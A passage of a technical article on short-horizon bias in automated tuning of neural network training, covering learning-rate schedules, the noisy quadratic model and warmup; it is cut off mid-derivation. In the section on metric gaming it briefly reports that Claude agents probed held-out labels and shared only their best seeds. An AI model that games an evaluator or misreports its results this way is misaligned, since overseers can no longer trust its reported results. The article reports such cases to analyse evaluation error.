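# Short-horizon bias in automated tuning of neural network training

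## Training runs, tuning loops and evaluation windows

Short-horizon bias is a systematic error in tuning neural network training. Full-length training runs take a lot of compute, so people and tuning programs usually test candidate settings on much shorter runs and keep whichever scores best. Some settings look good early but end worse than their rivals, and a tuner that sees only the early part will keep choosing them, however often it repeats the short trials. Wu, Ren and colleagues named the problem in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018), a study of programs that tune learning rates automatically. The bias now also affects AI agents that rewrite training code, because they judge their edits by brief trials.

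### Inside one training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes those numbers until the network's outputs fit a body of data. The loss is a single number that measures how poorly the outputs fit the data, so lower is better. For a language model, the loss is the average penalty for giving low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in a text.

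Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, showing how the loss would respond to a small change in each. A step of gradient descent moves every parameter a little way downhill:

θ_new = θ_old − α · g

Here θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and α for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Computing g over all the data at every step would take far too long, so the program estimates it from a small random sample, called a mini-batch. The estimate points roughly in the right direction, with a random error that changes from step to step. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Popular optimizers such as Adam elaborate on it but still have a learning rate that someone must set.

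The learning rate, like the batch size and the number of layers, is a hyperparameter, a setting that is not learned during training. The loss falls slowly if the learning rate is too small, and fluctuates or diverges if it is too large. The rate can change during a run according to a learning-rate schedule. In a typical schedule, it rises from near zero to a peak (warmup), stays there for a while (the stable phase) and then falls (decay).

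### The loop around the run

Call one training run under fixed choices an inner run, and call the process that picks those choices from the results of earlier runs the outer loop. A researcher who tries five learning rates and writes down the losses is already an outer loop. Automated versions come in three main kinds:

- Gradient-based meta-learning computes how the loss at the end of an inner run would respond to a small change in the hyperparameters, and then moves the hyperparameters downhill, much as SGD moves the weights.
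- Hyperparameter search, a central part of automated machine learning (AutoML), proposes a configuration, trains with it, reads off the loss on validation data (examples that play no part in training) and uses the result to propose the next.
- AI agents edit the training code itself, as in Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, where, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, each edit gets an experiment of about five minutes and survives only if the validation metric improves.

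All of these need many inner runs, hundreds at least and often thousands. Wu and colleagues point out that gradient-based tuning can take thousands of updates, each repeating the whole inner run, so its users settle for inner runs of perhaps a few hundred steps. The arithmetic is similar for the other kinds. A thousand one-week runs, one after another, take about nineteen years, while a thousand five-minute runs take three and a half days. Five minutes may allow very little training, though. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) ran a version of autoresearch on a small Apple desktop computer. In five minutes, the unchanged code trained a model of 50 million parameters for 20 steps, on 2.6 million tokens.

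### The meta-objective and horizon regret

Let c be a choice, such as a learning rate, a schedule or an edited training script. Write J_H(c) for the expected loss after H steps of an inner run under c, where the expectation averages over the random initial weights and the random mini-batches. J_H is the meta-objective, the quantity that the outer loop tries to minimise, and H is the evaluation horizon. The run that somebody actually wants has a different length T, the target horizon. If c_H is the candidate with the lowest J_H and c_T the candidate with the lowest J_T, then

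horizon regret = J_T(c_H) − J_T(c_T).

This is the extra loss at the target horizon from having used the short-run winner. It cannot be negative, since c_T is by definition the best candidate at T, and it is zero when the same candidate wins at both lengths. An invented example with two learning rates:

| Choice | Loss after 500 steps (H) | Loss after 20,000 steps (T) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 3.90 | 3.10 |
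| Learning rate 0.001 | 4.10 | 2.95 |

The smaller rate does better at 500 steps, so c_H is 0.0001. The larger rate does better at 20,000 steps, so c_T is 0.001. The horizon regret is 3.10 − 2.95 = 0.15. This calculation does not use the smaller rate's early lead of 0.20.

Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, use a measure of the same form for warmup length. They subtract the lowest loss at T among the warmups they tested from the loss at T of the warmup their method selected. They also observed a reversal like the one in the table, between two runs that both trained without failing. This kind of regret is relative to the candidates tested, so if they are all poor, the regret can be zero even though the final model is bad.

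If c is a schedule that ends with a decay timed to finish with the run, a 500-step trial with its own complete decay differs from the first 500 steps of a 20,000-step run, and the two can rank candidates differently. Topollai and Choromanska avoid this in their main experiments by holding the learning rate constant after warmup, so that they can evaluate one run at many horizons. Other schedules generally need a separate run for each length.

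### Comparing whole rankings

Regret looks only at the winner. To find out how well short runs order all the candidates, researchers use rank correlation, a number from −1 (exactly reversed order) to 1 (identical order). Add three more learning rates to the invented experiment and rank all five by loss, 1 being best:

| Learning rate | Rank after 500 steps | Rank after 20,000 steps | Difference squared |
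|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.0003 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.003 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's coefficient for n items without ties is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared rank differences. With S = 14 and n = 5, the coefficient is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. Kendall's coefficient is based on pairs of items. Six of the ten pairs are in the same order at both lengths and four are in the opposite order, so the coefficient is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. By either measure, the ranking from the short runs only weakly predicts the ranking from the long ones.

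The outer loop can choose badly even when the correlation is high. With five candidates, Spearman's coefficient is 0.9 if only the top two change places, and the loop picks the wrong one. The coefficient is the same if only the bottom two change places, but the regret is then zero. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a study of settings for fine-tuning language models on human preferences, therefore reports the final regret of whichever configuration leads at each checkpoint (a saved intermediate state of the run). Regret could reach zero well before the end, but the best checkpoint at which to choose a configuration differed between model sizes.

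*Hybrid Quantum Selection of Learning Rates in Language-Model Training* (2026) compares 16 learning-rate profiles from three checkpoints of one run, using rank correlation to measure how closely their ranking at shorter horizons matches their ranking after 200 steps. A one-step horizon gave unstable results, but every horizon from 10 to 150 steps agreed far better with the 200-step ranking. Because 200 steps is still a short run, this is weak evidence about how well short horizons predict rankings after many thousands of steps.

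### Four errors that look similar

A setting chosen on short runs can do worse than expected on long runs for reasons unrelated to run length, most commonly random noise. Two runs with identical settings end at different losses because the initial weights and the order of the data depend on a random seed (the number that starts the computer's random number generator). Zanolini and Le tested an edit that renamed a variable in the training script without changing the computation. The edit passed 8 of 20 checks that each compared one five-minute run of the edited script with one run of the original. When the check used three runs of each script and required a gain of nearly twice the run-to-run standard deviation, the edit passed none of six checks.

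Noise and short-horizon bias both add to the final loss, but it is possible to write them apart. Let ĉ be the candidate that happened to win the short trials. Then

J_T(ĉ) − J_T(c_T) = [J_T(ĉ) − J_T(c_H)] + [J_T(c_H) − J_T(c_T)].

The first bracket comes from luck at the evaluation horizon. It can have either sign, since luck may pick a configuration that is better at T than c_H. The second bracket is the horizon regret. Repeating the short runs with fresh seeds separates the two, because with enough repeats the first bracket goes to zero while the second does not change.

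*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats such repeats of an unchanged recipe as the control condition for any comparison between recipes, and finds a spread between training runs roughly twice as large as the usual error bar. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) builds the same test into an automated research system, which first measures the seed noise and later re-runs the leading candidates on seeds not used to find them. New seeds are necessary because the best of many noisy scores overstates, on average, how well that candidate performs. The problem is worst among the leading candidates. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), hyperparameters caused more variation than seeds over the whole search, but about the same amount within the best quarter of configurations, which is where an outer loop finds its winner.

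An outer loop can also overfit the validation set. The inner runs never train on the validation examples, but after hundreds of comparisons on them, the loop may have selected a setting that suits their peculiarities. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call this overtuning in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. They measure it as the test error of the currently leading configuration minus the lowest test error among all configurations that have led so far. This measure resembles horizon regret, except that the data changes between selection and evaluation instead of the run length. They reanalysed published searches, excluding those that never improved much on their starting configuration. About 60% of the remaining searches showed no overtuning, while about 10% ended with a configuration worse than the one they started from.

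Overfitting to the validation data can be tested without further training, by scoring the same models, trained for the same H steps, on data that the outer loop has never used. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports such a test with agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus, which revised training code for up to several hundred rounds on each of eight datasets. When the agents saw only validation scores, results on a hidden holdout set closely followed the validation results. When they had the validation examples themselves and were told to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Overfitting is therefore a less likely explanation where agents see only scores. However, both scores came from the same trained models, so their agreement is not evidence that an edit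 would still help in a longer run.

Outer loops often save money by shrinking the model as well as the run, but a setting that suits a small model may not suit a large one. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares five configurations on language models of 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and reports a Spearman correlation of 0.90 and a Kendall correlation of 0.80 between the two rankings. With no ties, this means the rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent configurations. Five configurations are few, and the paper also found that learning rates above 0.000005 could do well on the small model but cause overfitting on the large one. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* found no consistent link between how far apart two model sizes were and how well their rankings agreed.

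Separating the effects of model scale and run length requires a two-by-two experiment, with a small and a large model each trained for H steps and for T steps. A reversal in the candidates' ranking is due to the horizon if it appears when the small model is trained for longer, and to scale if it appears between the two models at equal run length. Both can happen at once, so designs with only two or three of the four cells can mislead.

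The remaining error is gaming the metric, where the outer loop raises its score without improving what the designers wanted to measure. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, distinguishes the evaluator, which produces the score a system optimizes, from the true quality of the work, which nobody can compute directly. One case Akhbari collects is the Automated Alignment Researcher, a group of nine Claude agents searching for better training methods. Some agents submitted both possible labels for a held-out example and compared the scores to learn the right answer. Others exploited noise by running many seeds privately and sharing only the best result.

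The test for gaming also keeps the run length fixed. One blocks the suspected shortcut and scores the work again, preferably with a different measure of the same quality, since Akhbari notes that some shortcuts do well even on a held-out part of the same data. This shrinks or removes a gain that came from gaming, but not one that came from short-horizon bias, because in that case the winning choice does give the lowest expected loss after H steps. Exposing short-horizon bias requires continuing to train the rival candidates to T, with the same model, data and metric and enough seeds to rule out luck.

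## Why a short window favours small learning rates

Mini-batch noise makes the weights fluctuate, which adds to the loss. Lowering the learning rate reduces these fluctuations within a few steps. It also slows learning in directions where the loss slopes gently, but that effect can take thousands of steps to show. In the lecture *Bilevel Optimization and Generalization*, Grosse (2022), who co-authored the 2018 paper, describes the large, immediate drop in training error that follows a cut in the rate. A tuner that measures the loss only a few steps ahead will therefore cut the rate as early as possible.

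### The noisy quadratic model

Wu and colleagues made this intuition exact with the noisy quadratic model, which treats the loss as a bowl. Along each direction the loss is a parabola, with a curvature h that is large where the bowl is steep and small where it is nearly flat. Put the lowest point at zero and write θ for the distance from it in one direction. The excess loss, meaning the loss above the lowest attainable value, is then

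½ Σ hθ²,

where the sum runs over all directions.

Each mini-batch shows the optimizer a bowl of the right shape in slightly the wrong place. In each direction the bowl's lowest point is displaced by a random amount c, with mean zero and variance σ². The mini-batch gradient is therefore h(θ − c), and one step of plain SGD with learning rate α gives

θ' = θ − αh(θ − c) = (1 − αh)θ + αhc.

Let A be the expected value of θ², the squared distance from the optimum. Squaring the last expression and averaging removes the cross term, because c has mean zero and does not depend on θ. What remains is a recurrence for each direction:

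A' = (1 − αh)²A + α²h²σ².

The first term is the old error, which shrinks at every step. The second is new error that the noise adds. If α stays fixed below 2/h, so that the steps do not overshoot further each time, A settles at a floor of αhσ²/(2 − αh). A higher rate reaches its floor sooner, but that floor is higher. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, used the same model to study batch size and found that increasing it also lowers the floor proportionally.

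Now suppose a tuner picks α afresh at every step to minimise the expected loss one step later. Its evaluation horizon is a single step. The expected excess loss after that step is

½ Σ h[(1 − αh)²A + α²h²σ²].

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives Σh²A = α Σh³(A + σ²), so the greedy rate is

α = Σh²A / Σh³(A + σ²).

Curvature is squared in the numerator and cubed in the denominator, so the steepest directions almost entirely determine the rate. Once they are close to the optimum, their A is small but their σ² is unchanged, so the formula gives a small rate even if the flat directions have hardly moved.

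### An example with two directions

One example has a steep direction and a shallow one, with h = (1, 0.01), σ² = (1, 100) and starting A = (1, 100). Each direction contributes 0.5 to the initial excess loss of 1. The best α for the first step would be 0.5 for the steep direction alone and 50 for the shallow one alone. The two directions must share a learning rate, and any rate above 2 makes the steep direction diverge, so the shared rate is far too low for the shallow one.

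The table follows the recurrence under the greedy rule and under a constant rate of 0.5.

| Steps | Greedy rate | Excess loss, greedy | Excess loss, constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.619 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.472 | 0.470 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.343 | 0.168 |
| 1,000, with the last 100 decayed | – | – | 0.006 |

After 10 steps the greedy rule has a clearly lower loss. It has cut the steep direction's share of the loss to 0.05, while the constant rate is stuck at its noise floor of 0.17. In the shallow direction the constant rate is already slightly ahead, 0.45 against 0.48, but the difference is too small to affect the total much.

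The two curves cross at about step 50. By then, 0.46 of the greedy rule's remaining excess loss of 0.47 lies in the shallow direction. A learning rate of 0.5 halves the excess loss in that direction every 69 steps, but at the rate the greedy rule has reached by step 1,000, halving it would take roughly 2,500 steps.

At step 1,000, nearly all of the constant run's loss comes from noise in the steep direction, which decaying the learning rate removes quickly. If the rate falls through 1/4, 1/5, 1/6 and so on to 1/103 over the last 100 steps, the run ends with a loss of 0.006. The greedy run's final loss is more than fifty times higher.

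This greedy tuner is given the exact curvature, noise and expected error, and it minimises its meta-objective perfectly at every step, so more seeds or a better search method would not help.

### The effect of the final decay

The constant run did well in the end because its learning rate was decayed. Without a decay, the best rate does not simply rise with the length of the run. In the two-direction example, the best fixed rate is about 0.18 for 10 steps, 0.33 for 50 and 0.17 for 1,000. Lengthening the run at first favours a higher rate, because the shallow direction has time to benefit. In much longer runs, the noise floor makes up most of the remaining loss, and a run that never decays can lower it only by using a lower rate throughout.

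Decaying the learning rate at the end of training reverses the ranking at 1,000 steps. With constant rates, 0.17 reaches a lower loss than 0.5 (0.063 versus 0.168). With a similar decay for both over the last 100 steps, 0.5 reaches the lower loss (0.006 versus 0.027). The decay removes the noise that raised the higher rate's loss and keeps its progress in the shallow direction.

Wu and colleagues show the same thing on a problem with 1,000 directions. They plotted the loss after various numbers of steps at a fixed learning rate, then the loss of the same runs after 50 more steps with the rate decaying exponentially. The first set of curves favours small rates and the second favours larger ones, with little obvious relation between them. An outer loop can therefore misjudge a rate because its trials are too short, stop before the decay, or both.

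Two recent analyses of related linear models suggest that learning-rate decay matters more as runs get longer. *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (Colomban, Bach and Schaipp, 2026) derives the exact excess loss of SGD on a least-squares problem whose curvatures follow a power law. With a well-tuned base rate, the final loss falls as a power of the run length. Any schedule that decays the rate over a fixed fraction of the run, however small, gives a strictly larger power than a constant rate does. The length of the decay changes only the constant factor, which is lowest when the rate falls linearly over the whole run.

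Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, use optimal control, a branch of mathematics for choosing a whole sequence of actions at once, to find the best possible schedule for a similar model. In one of their cases, the excess loss falls as T^−0.56 under the best constant rate and as T^−0.71 under the best schedule. Making the run ten times longer therefore cuts the excess loss by a factor of 3.6 with the constant rate and 5.2 with the schedule. They also find that the best constant rate falls as T grows, in line with the drop from 0.33 to 0.17 above.

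The best schedule in their theory depends on knowing T in advance. Bordelon and Mori point out that a schedule that must be ready to stop at any time cannot put off removing noise until the end. The greedy rule is the most extreme case, since it treats every step as the last.

### When the greedy choice is the right one

The bias vanishes if all directions have the same curvature. Wu and colleagues prove that, with a single direction and plain SGD, the greedy rate α = A/(h(A + σ²)) is optimal for every run length. Grosse explains that this is because a single number, A, then describes the whole state of training. A smaller A now always allows a smaller A later, so the greedy choice never hurts later progress. Under this rule, each step changes A to Aσ²/(A + σ²), so 1/A rises by 1/σ² per step and the error falls roughly as one over the number of steps.

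The paper extends the result to many directions that share the same curvature and noise. Equal curvature is enough for the recurrence, because when h is the same in every direction, adding up the recurrences gives one equation of the same form for the total of A, whatever the noise in each direction.

Removing the noise also makes the greedy choice optimal, provided the tuner sets both the learning rate and the momentum, which carries part of the previous step over into the next. On a noise-free quadratic, choosing both greedily is equivalent to conjugate gradient, a classical algorithm that reaches the lowest loss any gradient-based method can reach at each step.

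Plain gradient descent has no such guarantee. If σ² is zero in the two-direction example, learning rates of 1 and then 100 reach the optimum exactly in two steps, because each is the inverse of one of the curvatures. The greedy rule picks about 1.01 and then 50, which leaves an excess loss of 0.24 after the second step. The rule is still short-sighted, but it no longer favours ever smaller rates.

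A short window creates a bias towards small learning rates only when training is noisy and the curvature of the loss is uneven. Cutting the rate early helps in the short run by reducing the fluctuation that noise causes, and it does harm later only if the curvature is uneven. Neural network training normally meets both conditions, because mini-batches are noisy and the loss curves far more sharply in some directions than in others.

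### Experiments with perfect and near-perfect tuners

For the 1,000-direction problem, Wu and colleagues chose curvatures on which conjugate gradient converges as slowly as possible and set σ² = 1/h, as in the two-direction example. They compared three ways of setting the learning rate and momentum over 250 steps: a greedy schedule, a schedule optimised as a whole by gradient descent to minimise the loss at step 250, and the best fixed pair of values.

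| Schedule | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Optimized for step 250 | 4.25 |
| Best fixed rate and momentum | 42.19 |
| Greedy | 63.86 |

The greedy schedule did worse than no schedule. (These losses must leave out the constant noise term in the model's loss, which would be 500 here.) At first, the optimized schedule's high learning rate barely reduced the loss in the 50 steepest directions but steadily reduced it in the 50 flattest. The schedule began to lower the rate after 50 steps, and the total loss then fell sharply.

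The researchers had to cap the learning rate to keep the loss in every direction from rising above its starting value. Without the cap, the optimization found schedules that let the loss temporarily grow very large, which would be unstable on a realistic problem. When they repeated the experiment without noise, the greedy and optimized schedules matched, and both were nearly flat.

The paper then turns to real networks, where its tuner is a version of stochastic meta-descent, a gradient-based meta-learning method. The researchers gave the tuner exact gradients and far more computation than anyone would use in practice, so that bad results would come from the meta-objective and not from careless tuning. Grosse says that papers sometimes report success with the method only because their tuners did not optimise the meta-objective well enough. In such cases, a better tuner would make the final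 network worse.

#### Decay schedules fitted at four horizons

The first network experiment used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, and a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The schedule had the form

α_t = α_0 / (1 + t/5000)^β,

with the starting rate α_0 and the decay exponent β left for the tuner to choose. Momentum stayed at 0.9. Every inner run began from the same kind of warm start, a network already trained for 50 steps, because training behaves differently at the very beginning. The researchers then fitted the schedule for evaluation horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps.

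Short horizons favoured much faster learning-rate decay. The best β differed by more than two orders of magnitude between the 100-step and 20,000-step horizons. When the researchers trained networks for 20,000 steps under each schedule, the schedule fitted at 100 steps ended with a training loss more than three orders of magnitude above that of the schedule fitted at 20,000. Early in training, however, the short-horizon schedules had lower training losses.

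The thousandfold difference in training loss overstates the practical damage, because a network can fit MNIST almost perfectly, with a training loss close to zero. The schedules differed less in classification error, but the 100-step schedule still left the network badly undertrained, and the 1,000-step schedule gave noticeably worse test error than the longer ones.

#### Tuning during the run

Many tuners adjust the learning rate while the network trains instead of repeating the run. To test this approach, Wu and colleagues used the same kind of network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After every 10 training steps, the tuner made 100 updates to the learning rate and momentum, each based on the loss 5 steps ahead. Adaptation stopped after 25,000 steps, and each network then trained for another 25,000 steps with an exponentially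 decaying learning rate.

The tuner quickly reduced the learning rate to very small values, and training became very slow. Runs that started from widely different learning rates behaved alike. A fixed rate tuned by hand did far better on both datasets.

Since noise is part of the cause, the researchers also tried to remove it from the lookahead by using one mini-batch for all 5 steps. The tuner then chose very large learning rates instead of small ones, and training became unstable.

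The noisy quadratic shows why. If the tuner scores a step on the same mini-batch that produced the gradient, that batch's misplaced minimum looks like the true one. For a one-step lookahead, the loss to minimise becomes ½ Σ h(1 − αh)²(θ − c)², and the best rate is

α = Σh²(A + σ²) / Σh³(A + σ²).

This rate differs from the greedy rate only in the extra σ² in the numerator, but it does not fall as A shrinks. In the two-direction example, it stays at about 1.01 for the whole run. The tuner no longer accounts for the noise, even though the noise still moves the weights.

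Bae, Vicol and colleagues (2022) made use of this second failure in *Amortized Proximal Optimization*. Their tuner also looks one step ahead on the same mini-batch, but it prevents overly large learning rates by adding penalties for changing the network's predictions on other examples and for moving the weights too far. On CIFAR-10 this gave a reasonable schedule. When they kept the penalties but scored the step on a different mini-batch, the rate collapsed and long-term progress stopped, as in the 2018 experiments.

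With this method, Bae and colleagues beat the best fixed rate in all 16 combinations of network, dataset and optimizer that they tested for learning-rate tuning, though a hand-made decay schedule was still better in most of them. These results do not show that one step of lookahead provides enough information, because the strength of the penalties was itself a hyperparameter, which the researchers chose by validation accuracy from a grid of complete training runs. The tuning therefore still relied on a slow outer loop with a long horizon.

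### What the quadratic model leaves out

The model assumes that the gradient noise is independent across the directions that describe the curvature, which Zhang and colleagues call a nontrivial assumption. It also assumes that the noise stays equally strong throughout training. Zhang and colleagues set the noise equal to the curvature, a relation they found held closely in a convolutional network and moderately well in a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The model draws fresh data at every step, so it cannot represent overfitting. It also has a single minimum and a curvature that never changes.

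Even so, the model has predicted a good deal. Zhang and colleagues used it to predict how momentum, weight averaging and rescaling the gradient would change the benefit of larger batches, and their experiments on five network architectures largely agreed with the predictions. They also computed the best learning rate schedules for the model, which keep a high rate for most of the run and then decay roughly exponentially, much like the schedules people had found by trial and error.

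The assumption of fixed curvature causes trouble for the proposed cures. Wu and colleagues ended their paper with some optimism. If the bias needs noise and uneven curvature, larger batches might remove the noise, better preconditioning might remove the unevenness, and short-horizon tuning might start to work. Preconditioning rescales the gradient so that steep and flat directions behave more alike. Adam does this roughly, and K-FAC, a more elaborate optimizer, does it better.

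Both cures work in the model. With perfect preconditioning, the two directions in the example behave identically, and the greedy rule reaches an excess loss of 0.001 after 1,000 steps instead of stalling at 0.343. Zhang and colleagues found that an optimized schedule needs far fewer steps than a fixed rate when batches are small, but gives no advantage when they are large, because there is then no noise worth removing early. They also found that the two cures depend on each other, since stronger preconditioning raises the noise floor and so helps most with large batches.

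Results on real networks have been less favourable. *Stepping on the Edge* (Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues, 2024) tested two classical greedy tuners without mini-batch noise, by computing every gradient on the full training set. One tuner searches along the gradient for a step that lowers the loss sufficiently. The other fits a parabola to the loss along the gradient and steps to its lowest point. The training sets were subsets of about 1,000 to 4,000 examples, to keep full-batch training practical, and the models were image classifiers and a small language model.

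Both tuners did worse in the long run than a constant rate chosen by trial and error. The same happened with RMSProp, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient much as Adam does. In a separate check, the parabola rule reduced the loss more at each step than a rule that took steps twice as long, but it did worse over the whole run.

Roulet and colleagues trace the failure to changes in the curvature. In many networks the sharpness, which is the greatest curvature in any direction, rises during training. Under a constant learning rate α it stops rising at around 2/α, because steps begin to overshoot, which pushes the weights towards flatter regions. The greedy tuners avoid overshooting, so the sharpness keeps rising. This forces them to take smaller steps, which lets it rise further. In one experiment the learning rate fell by three orders of magnitude this way.

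This cannot happen in a fixed quadratic bowl, and Roulet and colleagues found that the same tuners can work well on linear models. Neural networks therefore have a second effect that makes short-sighted choices of learning rate harmful, even without noise. Like the first, it favours rates that are too small.

Greedy tuners can do better with mini-batches than without them. Roulet and colleagues confirm earlier reports that a line search can match or beat a constant rate at suitable batch sizes. They suggest that sharpness rises less when gradients are noisy, and that a search on a single mini-batch tends to choose larger steps than a search on all the data. The second explanation fits the formula above for same-batch scoring. The bias toward larger steps can partly cancel the short window's bias toward small ones, but the two balance only at the right batch size.

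These experiments do not rule out the 2018 suggestion entirely. The tuners set only the learning rate, but the guarantee for noise-free problems requires tuning momentum too, and RMSProp is a weak preconditioner compared with K-FAC. Still, even removing all the noise, which no larger batch could do, did not eliminate the bias.

A stronger preconditioner may also bring the problem back if the outer loop can tune it, because shrinking the preconditioner has the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Grosse expects the bias in any tuner that can change the learning rate, even indirectly. The lecture's examples include the small constant that limits Adam's step sizes, the similar damping setting in K-FAC, and batch normalization, a common network component that gradually lowers the effective learning rate during training.

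## How the best warmup, peak rate and decay depend on the length of training

One way to shorten a trial run is to stop a long run early, before its learning rate has decayed. The other is to fit a complete schedule, including the decay, into fewer steps. Wu and colleagues found that stopping early favours learning rates that are too small. A complete short run can instead favour a peak rate that is too large for a longer run.

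The two-direction example of the noisy quadratic model shows both errors. The best constant learning rate over 10 steps was 0.18. As the peak of a 1,000-step run with a linear decay to zero, 0.18 leaves an excess loss of about 0.086, while the best peak, about 0.7, leaves 0.007. But 0.7 is too high for a 10,000-step run with the same kind of decay, where it leaves 0.0020 and the best peak, about 0.09, leaves 0.0008. In 10,000 steps the shallow direction can converge even at a low rate, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from noise, which a lower peak reduces.

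### Peak rates chosen on complete short runs

In *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024) measured the second error in language models. They trained models of 50 million to 2.7 billion parameters in more than 250 runs. The runs ranged from 25 billion to 800 billion tokens, though only the two smallest models reached the longest length. Every run had a batch size of half a million tokens and its own complete cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along half a cosine wave, here to a tenth of the peak. For each model and run length, the researchers tried several peak rates, fitted a parabola to the final loss against the logarithm of the rate, and took the rate at its lowest point as the best.

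The best peak fell with run length in every model. These are the values for the smallest one:

| Training tokens | Best peak rate, 50 million parameters |
|---|---|
| 25 billion | 0.00154 |
| 50 billion | 0.00098 |
| 100 billion | 0.00061 |
| 400 billion | 0.00021 |

The decline follows a power law. For models of 760 million parameters and more, Bjorck and colleagues recommend converting the best rate at H into a rate for T with

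α_T = α_H · (T/H)^−0.32.

By this rule, a run ten times longer needs a peak about half as high. The decline was steeper in the two smallest models, with an exponent of 0.65 to 0.70. The researchers tested the power law on the 50-million-parameter model by fitting it to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and predicting the best rates for longer runs. The predictions were within 10 to 15% of the actual best rates, whereas the best rate at 100 billion tokens was more than 250% too high for 800 billion.

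Several checks support this result. Repeating one experiment with three seeds changed the estimated best learning rate by only a few percent. The best rate also fell when longer runs repeated the same 25 billion tokens, so the cause is the length of training and not the amount of fresh text. μP, which parametrizes a network so that the best learning rate carries over from small models to large ones, did not make it carry over from short runs to long ones.

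Getting the rate wrong often raises the loss only slightly. The losses from the three-seed experiment, with a 350-million-parameter model and 100 billion tokens, imply that missing the best rate by a factor of two adds about 0.007 to a loss of 2.91, and missing it by a factor of four adds about 0.028. Bjorck and colleagues also examined the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-1, an earlier language model from Meta. It used a peak rate of 0.0003, but extrapolating from runs of up to 100 billion tokens gives a best rate of 0.000115 for a trillion. They estimate that the higher rate added at most 0.027 to the loss, though they had no trillion-token run to confirm this.

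Later papers agree that the best peak learning rate falls as training gets longer, but not on how much. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) calls the decline at fixed batch size a robust finding and settles on an exponent of about 1/3, although two theoretical analyses predict 1/2. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) found only a slight decline in runs of up to 100 billion tokens. It used μP and trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

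### When a short-run rate carries over

In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) compared 11 optimizers, tuning them on models of 124 million parameters trained on 2.1 billion tokens. For most optimizers, the learning rate chosen in these short runs still held at 16.8 billion tokens, a run eight times longer. By contrast, Bjorck and colleagues' rule for large models would halve the rate over that range, and the exponent they measured at 125 million parameters would divide it by almost four.

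The gap may have three causes. First, even the longer of these runs is shorter than any that Bjorck and colleagues trained. Second, Semenov and colleagues let the rate decay to 1% of its peak instead of 10%. With a decay to 10%, a higher peak leaves a fairly high final rate and therefore more noise at the end of training. A decay to 1% removes most of that noise, so the choice of peak matters less. Third, the loss is flat around the best rate, so in a sweep of widely spaced rates, the same one can still give the lowest loss after the true optimum has moved.

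Reusing a peak rate tuned on a short run is therefore reasonable when the longer run is no more than about eight times as long, the rate decays almost to zero, and a loss difference of a few thousandths does not matter. For longer runs at the same batch size, it is safer to lower the peak rate, ideally using a scaling exponent measured on the same kind of model. If the batch size also grows, the correction changes, because the best rate is higher for larger batches.

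Other optimizer settings can also depend on run length. Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients, and its β₂ setting controls how far back that average reaches. When Semenov and colleagues re-tuned at 16.8 billion tokens, a β₂ of 0.999 beat the widely used 0.95, and they suggest raising it further for longer runs. The re-tuned settings also worked for runs twice as long. However, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) found no consistent improvement in benchmark scores when they raised β₂ from 0.95 to 0.99 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens. They describe this test in *LLM-jp-4*, a report on a family of Japanese language models.

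### Warmup that pays off late

Topollai and Choromanska studied warmup in models of 60, 100 and 350 million parameters. The learning rate rose linearly to its peak and then stayed there for the rest of a 128,000-step run, about 17 billion tokens. They tested up to 12 peak rates per model and many warmup lengths for each. This table shows the best warmup, in steps, for the 60-million-parameter model at two peak rates:

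| Peak rate | 8,000-step run | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 256 | 256 | 384 | 768 |
| 0.005 | 768 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |

At the higher rate, a tuner that stopped at 8,000 steps would choose a warmup about forty times too short for the full run.

The best run at each model size combined a high peak rate with a long warmup, which took up 23%, 39% and 31% of the 128,000 steps for the small, medium and large models. Warmups are usually far shorter. Bjorck and colleagues, for example, used 1% of the run or 1,000 steps, whichever was longer.

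Long warmup does more than prevent crashes. Of two stable runs with the same high peak rate, the one with the longer warmup had the higher loss at first but the lower loss later. The curves crossed after both warmups had ended, when both runs had the same learning rate.

#### A quadratic model with two directions

Their explanation uses the same quadratic bowl without noise, so a step simply multiplies the loss in each direction by (1 − αh)². With x = αh, each step at the peak rate lowers the logarithm of that loss by

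ρ(x) = −2 ln|1 − x|.

During a linear warmup, the rate passes through every value between zero and the peak, so the average reduction per step is

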